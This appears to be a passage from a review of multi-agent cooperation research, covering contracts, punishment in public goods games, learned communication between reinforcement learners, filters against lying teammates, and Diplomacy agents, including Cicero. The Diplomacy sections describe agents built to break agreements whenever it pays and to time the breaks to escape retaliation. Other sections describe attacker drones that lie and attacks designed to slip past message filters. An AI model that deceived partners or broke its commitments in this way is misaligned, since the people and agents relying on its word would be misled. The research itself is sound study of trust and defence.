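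Robots that can choose among mediators may also fail to cooperate because they choose different ones. Even if two mediators have the same sensible rule, each defects when it has only one client. Tewolde and colleagues therefore had each agent propose a mediator and then held an approval vote, with ties broken at random, so that only one proposal was in force. They consider finding a good proposal the critical task for both mediators and contracts. A vote also needs a reliable list of voters, because a firm that registers three robots in place of one gets three votes.

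### Contracts

A contract leaves the moves to the players and changes what they are worth. Suppose the robots agree that whoever defects on a cooperator pays it p points:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | p, 3 − p |
| **Defect** | 3 − p, p | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is better than defecting whenever the payment p is more than 1, whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − p. If the partner defects, cooperating earns p and defecting earns 1. With a payment of 1.5, for example, cooperating earns half a point more than defecting in both cases. The payment has to go to the victim. If an outsider collected it, cooperating with a defector would still earn 0, compared with 1 for defecting, so mutual defection would remain an equilibrium.

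Contracts tolerate errors better than grim trigger does. If an inspector independently misreads each robot's move 10% of the time, the payment has to be more than 1.25 instead of more than 1. Honest robots will sometimes pay each other by mistake, but these payments cancel out on average.

The agreement usually has to be mutual. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier result that players do not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each can promise payments without the other's consent. Later work has therefore studied contracts that take effect only once the players accept them, and payments that players commit to in small steps.

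A contract can be unfair even if both robots agree to it. Suppose a robot that defects on a cooperator must pay it 2, and the second robot must also pay the first 0.9 whenever both cooperate. Each robot still does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, but they end up with 2.9 and 1.1. Both gain compared with mutual defection, so a robot that can only accept or refuse the contract should accept. Nash's bargaining rule would give each robot 2, but nothing in the contract requires them to follow that rule. Tewolde and colleagues note that some forms of contract rule out wasteful outcomes in equilibrium but can leave the gains very unequal.

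### A theorem for all four devices

Tewolde and colleagues bring these arguments together in their Theorem 1. Take any game with a finite number of players and moves, played once with everyone choosing at the same time. Let s* be a Nash equilibrium of this game and a another combination of moves that gives every player more:

$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*) \quad\text{for every player } i .$$

Then players can obtain the payoffs of a in a *subgame perfect* equilibrium under a mediator or a contract. They can also do so under repetition or a reputation system with full histories if the chance of another round is high enough. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, a is mutual cooperation and s* is mutual defection.

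All four parts of the proof have the same structure as grim trigger. Players follow a, and if anyone departs from it they fall back on s*. Since s* is an equilibrium of the original game, no player can gain by abandoning the fallback alone, so the threat is credible. In repeated play, let g be the most that player i can gain from one deviation. The deviation doesn't pay if

$$g \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\bigl(u_i(a)-u_i(s^*)\bigr),$$

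which always holds when δ is close enough to 1. The reputation proof uses the same calculation with the standing norm.

The mediator in the proof plays a if everyone delegates and otherwise plays s* for those who did. A player who does not delegate while the others do can get at most its payoff from s*. Under the contract, every player pays a sum M to each other player who follows a, where M is more than anyone could gain by changing moves. If all comply, the payments cancel. The proof also covers the proposal and voting stage, where everyone proposes the same mediator or contract, approves no other, and plays s* if a different one wins. Since the others would ignore any rival proposal, no player gains by backing one.

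The theorem does not establish whether players will reach this equilibrium. Universal defection, with every contract rejected, remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four devices. If the partner will defect in every round, a player that cooperates loses a point and gains nothing. If the partner won't delegate or sign, offering to do so has no effect. The devices turn a dilemma with one bad equilibrium into something like the stag hunt, which also has a good equilibrium, but players need to expect each other to cooperate to reach it.

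How confident a robot must be in its partner depends on the device. At δ = 0.8, a robot that plays grim trigger gains 3 points over always defecting if its partner also plays grim trigger, and loses 1 if the partner always defects. It should therefore play grim trigger only if it thinks there is at least a one in four chance that its partner will too. Delegating to the mediator or accepting the equal contract is worthwhile if there is any chance that the partner will do the same, because the robot loses nothing if the partner refuses. This may partly explain why the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated more under mediators and contracts than under repetition or reputation.

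### Punishment in groups

Refusing to cooperate with a defector hurts only the defector when there are two players, but in a group it also hurts everyone who cooperated. *Why People Punish Defectors*, by Henrich and Boyd (2001), cites evolutionary models in which reciprocity is unlikely to sustain cooperation among more than about ten individuals unless they are close relatives. Penalizing only the defector avoids harming the others, but someone must give up some of their own payoff to impose the penalty.

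*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public goods game in which seven players have 20 tokens each and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. After the contribution stage, players in a group that allows sanctions can spend further tokens on punishment, and each token spent removes 3 from the punished player.

If everyone contributes everything, each player ends this stage with 32 tokens. A contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the player who gave it. A lone free rider who withholds all 20 therefore gains about 15.4 and ends with 47.4. Five punishment tokens remove 15, not quite enough to deter free riding. Six remove 18 and leave the free rider with 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. The six contributors can impose this punishment by spending one token each.

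But after one player has free-ridden, a contributor has 27.4 tokens if it doesn't punish and 26.4 if it does. Punishing can't bring back the missing contribution, so in a final round no self-interested player would punish, and the threat of punishment won't deter a free rider who knows this.

In earlier rounds, punishment may earn the punisher more than it costs. If the free rider reforms, each of the others receives an extra 4.6 tokens per round, so a contributor who paid all six punishment tokens alone would be ahead after two such rounds. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this function of punishment "labor recruitment" and distinguishes it from reducing the free rider's advantage. Second-order free riding is still tempting, because the punisher would gain more if another player paid for the punishment.

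Errors in identifying free riders increase the punishment needed to deter them. Suppose the players misjudge a contributor as a free rider 10% of the time, and a free rider as a contributor equally often. Free riding then raises the expected penalty by only 80% of 18, or 14.4 tokens, which is less than the 15.4 it gains. Deterrence now requires seven punishment tokens. With everyone contributing, mistaken punishments would destroy an average of 19.6 tokens per round, including what the punishers spend. That is nearly a quarter of the 84 tokens that full cooperation adds to the group's total, and it excludes losses from retaliation by players who feel unfairly treated.

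### Who pays the punishers

Second-order free riding can undo cooperation in stages. Players who contribute but never punish do slightly better than those who do both, so if others imitate the more successful players, punishers become rare. Free riding on the pool then becomes advantageous again, and contributions fall too.

Henrich and Boyd criticise three common ways around this problem. Some theories assume that a state or another outside institution does the punishing, which leaves the burden of punishing outside the model without explaining who bears it. Others assume that punishers lose nothing by punishing, but the problem returns if they lose even a little. The rest have players punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. In the seven-player game, a single token is enough to deter a player from saving its own punishment token,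 since it takes 3 from the player punished, but someone has to spend that token too.

Henrich and Boyd's own solution is conformity. In their model, people copy successful behaviour but also, to some extent, whatever is common. Let α be the weight on copying the majority, between 0 and 1. Conformity alone would have to outweigh success, with α above one half, to keep people cooperating without punishment. Keeping them punishing takes much less. If nearly everyone cooperates, punishers only pay when somebody defects by mistake, so they do almost as well as those who never punish. If φ is the cost of punishing, ρ the harm it does and e the rate of mistakes, the necessary weight is roughly

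$$\alpha \approx \frac{e\,\varphi}{\rho}.$$

With a cost of 1, a harm of 3 and mistakes 1% of the time, α needs to be only about 0.003. Punishing non-punishers costs even less, because it is needed only when a second mistake follows the first. With enough levels of punishment, any amount of conformity keeps the highest level stable. This makes punishing worthwhile at the level below, and so on down to cooperation.

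Conformity, the tendency to copy the majority, explains why punishment persists once it is common. Henrich and Boyd rely on competition between groups to explain how it spreads further. Their theory is about people, who tend to conform. A reinforcement learner that maximises only its own score has no such tendency, so a designer would have to add it.

Another approach is *pool punishment*, in which players pay in advance into a fund that punishes free riders, much as taxes pay for police. Some players will try not to pay, and *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* examines a fund that punishes them before it punishes those who withheld contributions to the public good. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in earlier models such funds rarely emerge in large populations,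 even when participation is optional. In the paper's own model, a matching fund that rewards cooperators, including those who pay for punishment, can move a population from free riding to pool punishment, after which the reward fund disappears.

Many other models let players opt out, interact mainly with neighbours, or build a reputation. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* observes that the two free-rider problems can be solved together when one of the known mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation is already present. Punishment may therefore strengthen cooperation that another mechanism supports, but it is unlikely to start cooperation on its own.

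### What punishment can sustain

Punishment can enforce a behaviour whether or not it is useful. If six players will each spend a token to take three from anyone who breaks a rule, breaking it costs 18 tokens. Self-interested players will then obey any rule that costs them less than 18, including a rule to throw ten tokens away every round. The classic reference for this point is Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) suggests that the existence of many stable equilibria helps explain why societies facing the same problem have such different institutions.

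The same applies to the other devices. If "cooperate" means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting a rival, grim trigger sustains a cartel under the same condition on δ.

People have enforced harmful rules in laboratory experiments. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) changed the public goods game so that contributing made the group poorer. Each unit a player gave returned 0.2 to each of the four members, so a fifth was lost. Without punishment, players gave an average of 0.7 units per round. With punishment they gave 3.4, and each ended the experiment 10.8 units poorer on average, after allowing for what they spent on punishing. In a version where contributions neither helped nor hurt the group, punishment raised them from 1.6 to 5.6.

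Revenge is an unlikely explanation, because players did not learn who had punished them and their identifiers changed every round. Abbink and colleagues then showed the instructions for the harmful game to new participants and paid them for guessing which judgement the others would give most often. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group. The participants may have been applying a rule useful in ordinary public goods games. Some had also seen the record of an earlier group that could punish, and those who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as more inappropriate.

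## Experiments on learned communication in teams with one reward

Agents that share a reward do not need enforcement, but they still need a common code. Most of the experiments below test whether neural networks can develop one through training. The networks start with random weights and symbols that have no meaning, and only the team's score guides their learning.

### Messages as ordinary actions

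Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two training methods and tested them on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light that the prisoner can leave on or off. The prisoners have no other way to communicate. The prisoner in the room may announce that every prisoner has now been there. The team scores 1 if the announcement is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes it before time runs out.

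In the first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is just another action. At each step, an agent's network takes in what the agent sees, the last message it received and a memory of earlier steps. It estimates how much reward the team will collect after each possible action, and does the same for each possible message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, but occasionally picks at random in order to explore. Training then reduces the squared error

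$$\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(o',u') - Q(o,u)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where Q(o, u) is the estimate for action u after observation o, r is the reward that followed, o′ is the next observation and γ is the weight on future rewards. The same rule applies to messages, so a sender becomes more likely to repeat a message if a good score follows it.

But the score also depends on the listener. If one prisoner uses the light sensibly and the next one misreads it, the team may get −1, and training then discourages the sensible use.

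### Messages that carry gradients

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), connects the agents' networks during training. The sender's network produces a number m instead of picking a symbol. The system adds random noise, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and feeds this value m̂ into the listener's network. The listener's error L is now a smooth function of the message, so the training algorithm can calculate how a slightly higher or lower message would have changed it. The chain rule carries this information back to the sender's settings θ:

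$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat m}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat m}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The sender therefore learns in which direction to change its message, while a RIAL sender learns only how well the team scored. After training, the agents work without this connection and send 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise pushes messages towards the two extremes during training, so rounding them loses little information.

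A small example from Foerster and colleagues shows the difference between RIAL and DIAL. One agent sees a random digit s₁, either 0 or 1, and sends one bit to its partner. The partner sees its own random digit s₂ and picks an action a, either 1 or 2. The reward is (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a). Until the agents share a code, every message earns 0 on average, so a RIAL sender has no basis for choosing between them. The DIAL gradient also depends on what the listener saw and did, so its updates don't cancel out.

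With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 games. From the third day on, the light showed the next prisoner whether one or two of them had already visited. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all agents used copies of one network. RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents without a light.

In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's. Each received one bit per step from the other, for a total of four bits before the final guess, which is enough to distinguish ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code and reached the best possible score, while RIAL failed to learn. In a third game, the agents saw coloured digits and could use one bit to report either the colour or whether the digit was odd. Reporting whether it was odd earned a higher reward. DIAL again clearly outperformed RIAL, which switched between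 poor codes.

DIAL requires someone who can train all the networks together. Two rival firms could use it for their robots only if they gave a common trainer access to both firms' networks.

### What to send, when and to whom

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, dropped symbols altogether. In their system, CommNet, each agent j keeps a list of numbers h_j that summarises its situation. Before acting, each of the J agents receives the average of the others' lists,

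$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{i \neq j} h_i ,$$

updates its own list, and may repeat the exchange. Gradients flow through the averages, as in DIAL.

In one test of CommNet, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers. CommNet agents trained by reinforcement pulled 94% of the levers on average, compared with 59% for agents without communication. The agents without communication are a weak baseline, since pulling levers at random would give 67%. Another test simulated a road junction where cars saw only the squares next to them. With the same simple type of network in each case, at least one collision occurred in 20.6% of runs without communication, 15.8% with discrete symbols and 2.2% with CommNet.

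CommNet agents broadcast to everyone all the time. *When to Communicate* (2026) points out that this makes CommNet unsuitable where sharing information can hurt the agent that shares it. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) introduced IC3Net, which adds a gate that lets each agent decide at every step whether to speak, and gives each agent its own reward. They tested it on predators searching a grid for a motionless prey. When predators earned more if others also reached the prey, they spoke almost all the time. When they earned less if others also reached it, they spoke while searching and went silent once they had arrived.

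For teams with one reward, Singh and colleagues suggest leaving the gate open, which fits the theorem that full reporting is optimal when messages are free. They did so in their own junction tests, where the cars saw only their own position. At medium difficulty, IC3Net succeeded in 89% of runs and CommNet in 54%. This improvement is evidence that individual rewards remedy the credit problem, but not that learned silence helps, since the gate stayed open.

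Choosing whom to address is more useful to a team. In TarMAC, which Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, developed, each message has a content v and a signature k describing whom it might concern. A listener j produces a query q_j describing what it needs and gives sender i's message the weight

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},$$

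where d is the length of the signature. It then acts on the weighted sum of the contents. An agent looking for something blue, for example, learned to attend to a teammate that was passing a blue object.

Addressing messages to specific teammates helps when agents need different things. When four agents on a large map were all looking for a red target, TarMAC and plain averaging of messages both succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the agents had different target colours, TarMAC succeeded 85.8% of the time and averaging 82.4%. A second round of communication before each move made a larger difference. On a hard version of the traffic junction task, the success rate was 74.1% without communication, 78.9% with CommNet, 84.6% with one round of TarMAC and 97.1% with two.

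### Why codes are hard to learn

A speaker and a listener have to change together. Suppose one robot can see whether there is oil in the east aisle, and its partner should avoid that aisle only if the chance of oil is above one half. There is oil 20% of the time. Early in training, the first robot happens to beep 60% of the time when there is oil and 40% of the time when there isn't. After a beep, the chance of oil is only 27%, so the partner should keep using the aisle. It should avoid the aisle after a beep only if beeps are more than four times as likely with oil as without. Until the partner responds to beeps, the first robot gets no reward for making them more informative.

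Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) describe this trap in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They say that rewarding agents for behaving somewhat randomly, a common way to make them explore, worsens the trap by pushing the speaker back towards noise. To counter it, they added two terms to the training objective, one for the speaker and one for the listener.

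The speaker's term encourages *positive signalling*, or sending different messages in different situations. It is based on the mutual information between the message m and everything the speaker has experienced, x:

$$I(m;x) = H(m) - H(m\mid x).$$

H measures unpredictability. The information is high if the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often but its choice of symbol is predictable from what it has seen. Maximising the information directly gave poor results, so Eccles and colleagues instead kept the second term near a moderate target. The listener's term encourages *positive listening*, or acting differently after different messages, by rewarding a large difference between the listener's action probabilities with and without the messages.

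They tested the biases on two tasks, with 50 training runs for each setting. In one, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. In the other, Treasure Hunt, a finder could locate treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but never reach it, while a collector could reach it but was slow to find it. The table gives the share of runs that beat the best possible or best observed result without communication.

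| Training bias | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In the digit task, the listening bias first increased what the speaker could gain from the channel, and later what the listener could gain. The signalling bias increased them in the reverse order. This supports the idea that each side needs the other to start using the channel first. However, neither bias rewards agents for giving messages useful meanings. In a typical Treasure Hunt pair trained with both biases, the finder reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left the collector to search the rest.

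More recent methods haven't solved the problem. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, compared learned codes with a code they wrote by hand. In each task, one agent knew which of four targets was correct and its partner didn't. The channel carried two bits per decision, exactly enough to identify the target. They trained 25 teams for each condition. The table gives average success rates.

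| Task | No messages | Learned code | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft guides a ground vehicle | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two robot arms move one bar | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Two humanoids carry one object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The humanoids didn't need messages because they held fixed handles, through which each could feel where the other was going. The ground vehicle had no source of information except messages, and learning worked well there, although a scripted vehicle without messages still scored 0.24. The arms were the difficult case. The arm that wasn't given the target could get part of the way without messages, and the learned code was not statistically better than sending none. RIAL scored 0.69, somewhat better than the researchers' own channel, which is derived from DIAL.

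The hand-written code used the same two bits, so two bits were enough. Chauhan and Bera then gave new speakers a partner that had already learned to act on the hand-written code, and success rose to 0.86. Part of this gain may have come from the movement skills and extra training that these teams inherited. The result still shows that learners can find and keep a good code if their partner already acts on messages. It is unclear whether the biases of Eccles and colleagues would help the arms, because Chauhan and Bera report results with them only for the ground vehicle, where the biased channel scored 0.93, slightly below the unbiased one. The study also used only one family of training algorithms.

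### Testing whether messages matter

Agents can appear to communicate when they don't. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games with new random payoffs in every round. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action, which looks like announcing a plan. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, throughout training, the correlation between the messages sent and the sender's actions hardly changed. In the smallest games it was 0.198, compared with 0.202 when the messages arrived intact.

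The correlation between an agent's messages and its actions was a by-product of the network's design. One set of internal features produced both, so situations that led to the same action tended to lead to the same message. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, the correlation fell to 0.028. The agents also had little use for messages, because both could see all the payoffs.

A better test is to intervene. One holds fixed everything else the listener observes, o, changes the message, and records how the listener's action probabilities respond. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication. In standard notation it is the mutual information between message m and the listener's action a, with o fixed:

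$$\sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a\mid o,m)\,\log_2\frac{p(a\mid o,m)}{p(a\mid o)} .$$

The influence is one bit if a listener always turns left after one message and right after another, and the two messages are equally likely. It is zero if the listener behaves the same way after both. In the trained pairs, changing the message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

Simpler checks can miss communication or suggest it where there is none. Suppose a speaker always announces its action truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. If the best reply to each action is left in half the games and right in the other half, the announcements will not correlate with the listener's actions across games, even though the listener depends on them. Blanking out the channel after training can make a network fail merely because the input is unfamiliar. According to *Emergent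 Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a channel may also improve training by giving the networks extra capacity, even if it carries no communication.

Lowe and colleagues studied mixed-motive games, so their results don't show how often teams with one reward babble unnoticed. In Treasure Hunt, Eccles and colleagues confirmed that the code worked by replacing the finder's messages with the symbol most closely linked to a particular tunnel. The collector in a typical pair then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, instead of 101.

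### Strangers, people and narrow channels

A code that agents learn within one team may fail with partners from another. Chauhan and Bera paired the aircraft from each training run with the ground vehicles from all the others, which gave 600 combinations, and success fell from 0.98 to 0.14. The best translation they could construct between the codes left at least 77% of that gap, so the codes differed by more than a swap of symbols. The lever players who learned to match only their own training partners had the same problem.

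People can't easily read the codes that agents learn, especially when the messages are lists of numbers. Discrete symbols are easier to interpret, and *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that they performed about as well as continuous messages in several tasks, even with a small vocabulary.

Another solution is to teach agents a language defined by people, so that they don't have to invent a code. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to describe what they observe in such a language and to interpret these descriptions, while also learning to act. These agents outperformed teams with invented codes and adapted better to new partners. However, someone has to supply the right descriptions for training.

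Language models can already use ordinary language, but reinforcement learners are smaller and react faster. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers therefore taught reinforcement learners to understand ordinary sentences. A separate network first learned to compress sentences into short lists of numbers, and the agent then learned to act on those lists. The agent handled new messages well, which the researchers attribute to the variety of its training messages.

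Agents often perform well with little bandwidth. Das and colleagues cut the content of each TarMAC message from 64 numbers to one, and performance at the junction fell only slightly. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) trains agents to send messages that reduce uncertainty about what will happen next, and reports that they still performed well when the messages were heavily compressed.

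Lost messages are harder to deal with. If a radio link drops 90% of messages at random, each gap lasts ten steps on average, and the last message received is soon out of date. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Herald, a module that predicts the missing messages from earlier ones and estimates how reliable each prediction is. In battles in the video game StarCraft, teams using Herald kept 92.1% of the win rate they had with a perfect link. Herald can be added to trained agents without changing their policies.

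### Faulty and hostile teammates

Learning to rely on messages makes a team vulnerable to bad ones. A false message can do more harm than a lost one because it can mislead the listener as well as withhold information. False messages can arise even when all teammates share a reward, since a sensor may fail or an attacker may take over an agent.

Compromised agents can often be identified. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) looked for them among simulated traffic signals that had learned to communicate, using both the signals' behaviour and how much weight the trained system gave to their messages. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. With 100 signals, the method scored 0.982 against two kinds of attack; with 25, it scored 0.843 against an attack that altered observations.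 Murimi stresses that detecting an attack is not the same as limiting the damage.

To limit the damage from false messages, receivers need to decide how much to believe each one. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a team of drones has to relay a baton to a goal. One drone is an attacker that lies about its position and about obstacles, and another is honest but inaccurate. Each drone compares the others' reports with its own sensor readings. The more a report contradicts those readings, the more the drone lowers its trust in the sender. It then weights each report in proportion to that trust.

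Over 100 rounds, the baton reached the goal 99% of the time with learned trust and 2% of the time when the drones believed everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, final trust in the attacker averaged 0.01, while the inaccurate drone kept a median of 0.53 and the healthy ones never fell below 0.74. Graded trust worked better than two simpler rules. A rule that excluded only the worst offender identified the attacker 98% of the time, but only 34% of relays succeeded because it trusted the inaccurate drone completely. A rule that used only the three drones with the fewest contradictions succeeded in 86% of relays. The researchers tuned the method on the same simulated run they report, so the 99% may be optimistic. The method also assumes a single attacker, since several who agreed with one another could outvote the healthy drones.

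Agents can also learn trust directly from reward. In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), agents that had to reach agreement learned which neighbours to ignore, and they agreed significantly more often as a result. But they trusted few neighbours, and an agent often relied on a neighbour that ignored it.

No filter can stop every attack without also hampering honest agents, because a capable attacker can imitate honest messages as closely as it needs to. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) therefore proposes judging a filter by the damage the strongest attack can still do. In one experiment, an attack designed to get past the filter reduced the team's performance by 21%, compared with 37% without a filter.

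## Experiments on negotiation and broken agreements in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players with conflicting interests make deals every turn and then decide whether to keep them. Seven players each control a European power, and the first to capture 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Units of equal strength block each other, so players usually need help to advance. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) gives the example of an army in Burgundy and a rival army in Gascony that both try to enter Paris. Neither gets in unless another unit supports one of them, and that unit may belong to a different player.

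Each turn, the players negotiate in private and then reveal all their moves at the same time. The negotiation is cheap talk, because players can make any legal move regardless of what they promised. A version without negotiation, called No-Press, has the same board, moves and winning condition, so researchers can add or remove talk without changing anything else. They can also compare each promise with the move that followed.

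### Teaching silent players to make deals

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, added negotiation to agents that use two neural networks, without training the networks further. Both networks had been trained for the silent game, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. The policy network suggests moves, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. To choose a move, an agent samples candidates from the policy network, simulates what the other six players might do, and picks the candidate that gives it the best average chance of winning.

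Their contracts restrict two players' moves for the next turn only. Under the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, the only contract available is peace, which forbids each player to attack the other's units or supply centres or to help anyone else do so. It takes effect if both players propose it. Under *Propose-Choose*, a contract specifies every move both players will make. Each player can offer one contract to each of the others, then picks one from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so a greedy offer is likely to lose to a fairer one from someone else.

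An agent decides whether to propose a peace contract by simulating the next turn with and without it. To simulate the turn with the contract, the agent sets the probability of every forbidden move to zero and scales up the other probabilities. It proposes peace if its estimated chance of winning is higher with the contract.

Exact joint moves are harder to evaluate because there are between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn. The agent samples promising moves for itself and its partner, pairs them up, and ranks the pairs by the product of the two players' gains (the Nash product). Each player's gain depends on what it could get without this deal, including through deals with other players, so the agent simulates those negotiations too.

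Suppose Red would win 15% of the time without a deal and Green 10%. One contract would raise their chances to 21% and 12%, and another to 18% and 13%. The first contract ranks higher because the product of the two players' gains, in percentage points, is 6 × 2 = 12, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 for the second. If Green could reach 11.5% through a deal with Blue, its gains would be measured from 11.5%. The products would then be 6 × 0.5 = 3 and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so Green's better alternative would make the second contract, which is better for Green, rank higher.

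Kramár and colleagues first made all contracts binding and mixed negotiating agents with silent ones in every proportion, running 10,000 games for each mixture. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with Propose-Choose, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more partners to make deals with.

### Breaking the deals

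The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A *Simple Deviator* agrees to deals like any other negotiator but chooses its moves as if it had made none. A *Conditional Deviator* assumes its partner will keep the contract, looks for its best move on that assumption, and breaks the contract whenever doing so gives it a better chance of winning. Even Simple Deviators clearly beat agents that always kept their word, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents.

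One defence, used by *Binary Negotiators*, is to stop dealing for the rest of the game with anyone who has broken a contract. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators.

*Sanctioning Agents* go further and try to make the deviator lose. After player j breaks a contract with player i, player i chooses its moves to maximise

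$$V_i - \alpha V_j ,$$

where V_i and V_j are the two players' estimated chances of winning and α is the weight on harming the deviator. Kramár and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose one move would leave the victim with a 20% chance and the deviator with 15%, and another would leave them with 18% and 10%. An agent with α = 0 picks the first. With α = 1 the scores are 5 and 8, so the Sanctioning Agent picks the second and gives up two points of its own chance to take five from the deviator.

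When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, they won much more often than Conditional Deviators. They also kept the benefits of negotiation, because they behave like ordinary negotiators until someone breaks a contract with them. Only the victim retaliates, so the punishment is a form of direct reciprocity and does not depend on reputation.

One reason Conditional Deviators are easy to deter is that they break contracts for even a slight gain and so provoke retaliation early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a threshold and a measure of how much retaliation could hurt it falls below another. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents, and kept the pair with the highest win rate.

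| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The best Learned Deviator kept nearly all its contracts and broke the others late. Its remaining 1.7% advantage is tiny. If every game has one winner, it wins about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent. Its high success rate after a break is not evidence that breaking contracts wins games, because the deviator waits for positions where its opponents can do little to stop it.

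### How stable the sanctions are

A population of Sanctioning Agents is not quite in equilibrium, because an agent could do slightly better by switching to the Learned Deviator's strategy. If more agents switched, the others would have to sanction more often, which lowers their own chances of winning. Some of them would then gain by leaving the punishment to the rest, which is second-order free riding. Kramár and colleagues therefore call the population a "near-equilibrium".

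Cooperation is hard to sustain partly because each game ends. A player whose partner breaks an agreement near the end has little time to retaliate, much as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bachrach and Kramár suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, may be needed to stop cooperation from eroding.

The experiment shows that sanctions can make promise-keeping profitable, but it does not show that agents would learn to impose them. Kramár and colleagues wrote the sanctioning rule, chose its strength, α, and froze the networks. Only the deviator's two thresholds adapted to the opponents. A learner that could adjust α might lower it whenever sanctioning made it lose games.

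Broken agreements were also unusually easy to detect, because the contracts listed the permitted moves and the game revealed every move. Mistaken punishments, which can make sanctions very wasteful in the public goods game, therefore did not occur. It is harder to tell whether a promise made in ordinary language has been broken, as the dispute over Cicero shows.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

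*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a system from Meta that negotiates with people in English. A planning program chooses Cicero's moves, and a language model trained on human Diplomacy conversations writes its messages. For each message, the planner gives the language model an "intent", which consists of the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it is trying to get the recipient to make.

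To train the language model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they implied. People sometimes lie, so the moves they actually made would have been misleading labels. The researchers therefore trained the labelling program only on a "truthful" subset, in which a lie detector had found no sign of deception about a player's orders. This taught the language model to write what an honest player with a given plan would write. During play, Cicero based its messages on the move it intended to make that turn. Filters then removed many messages that contradicted this plan, and others that would have harmed Cicero by revealing the plan.

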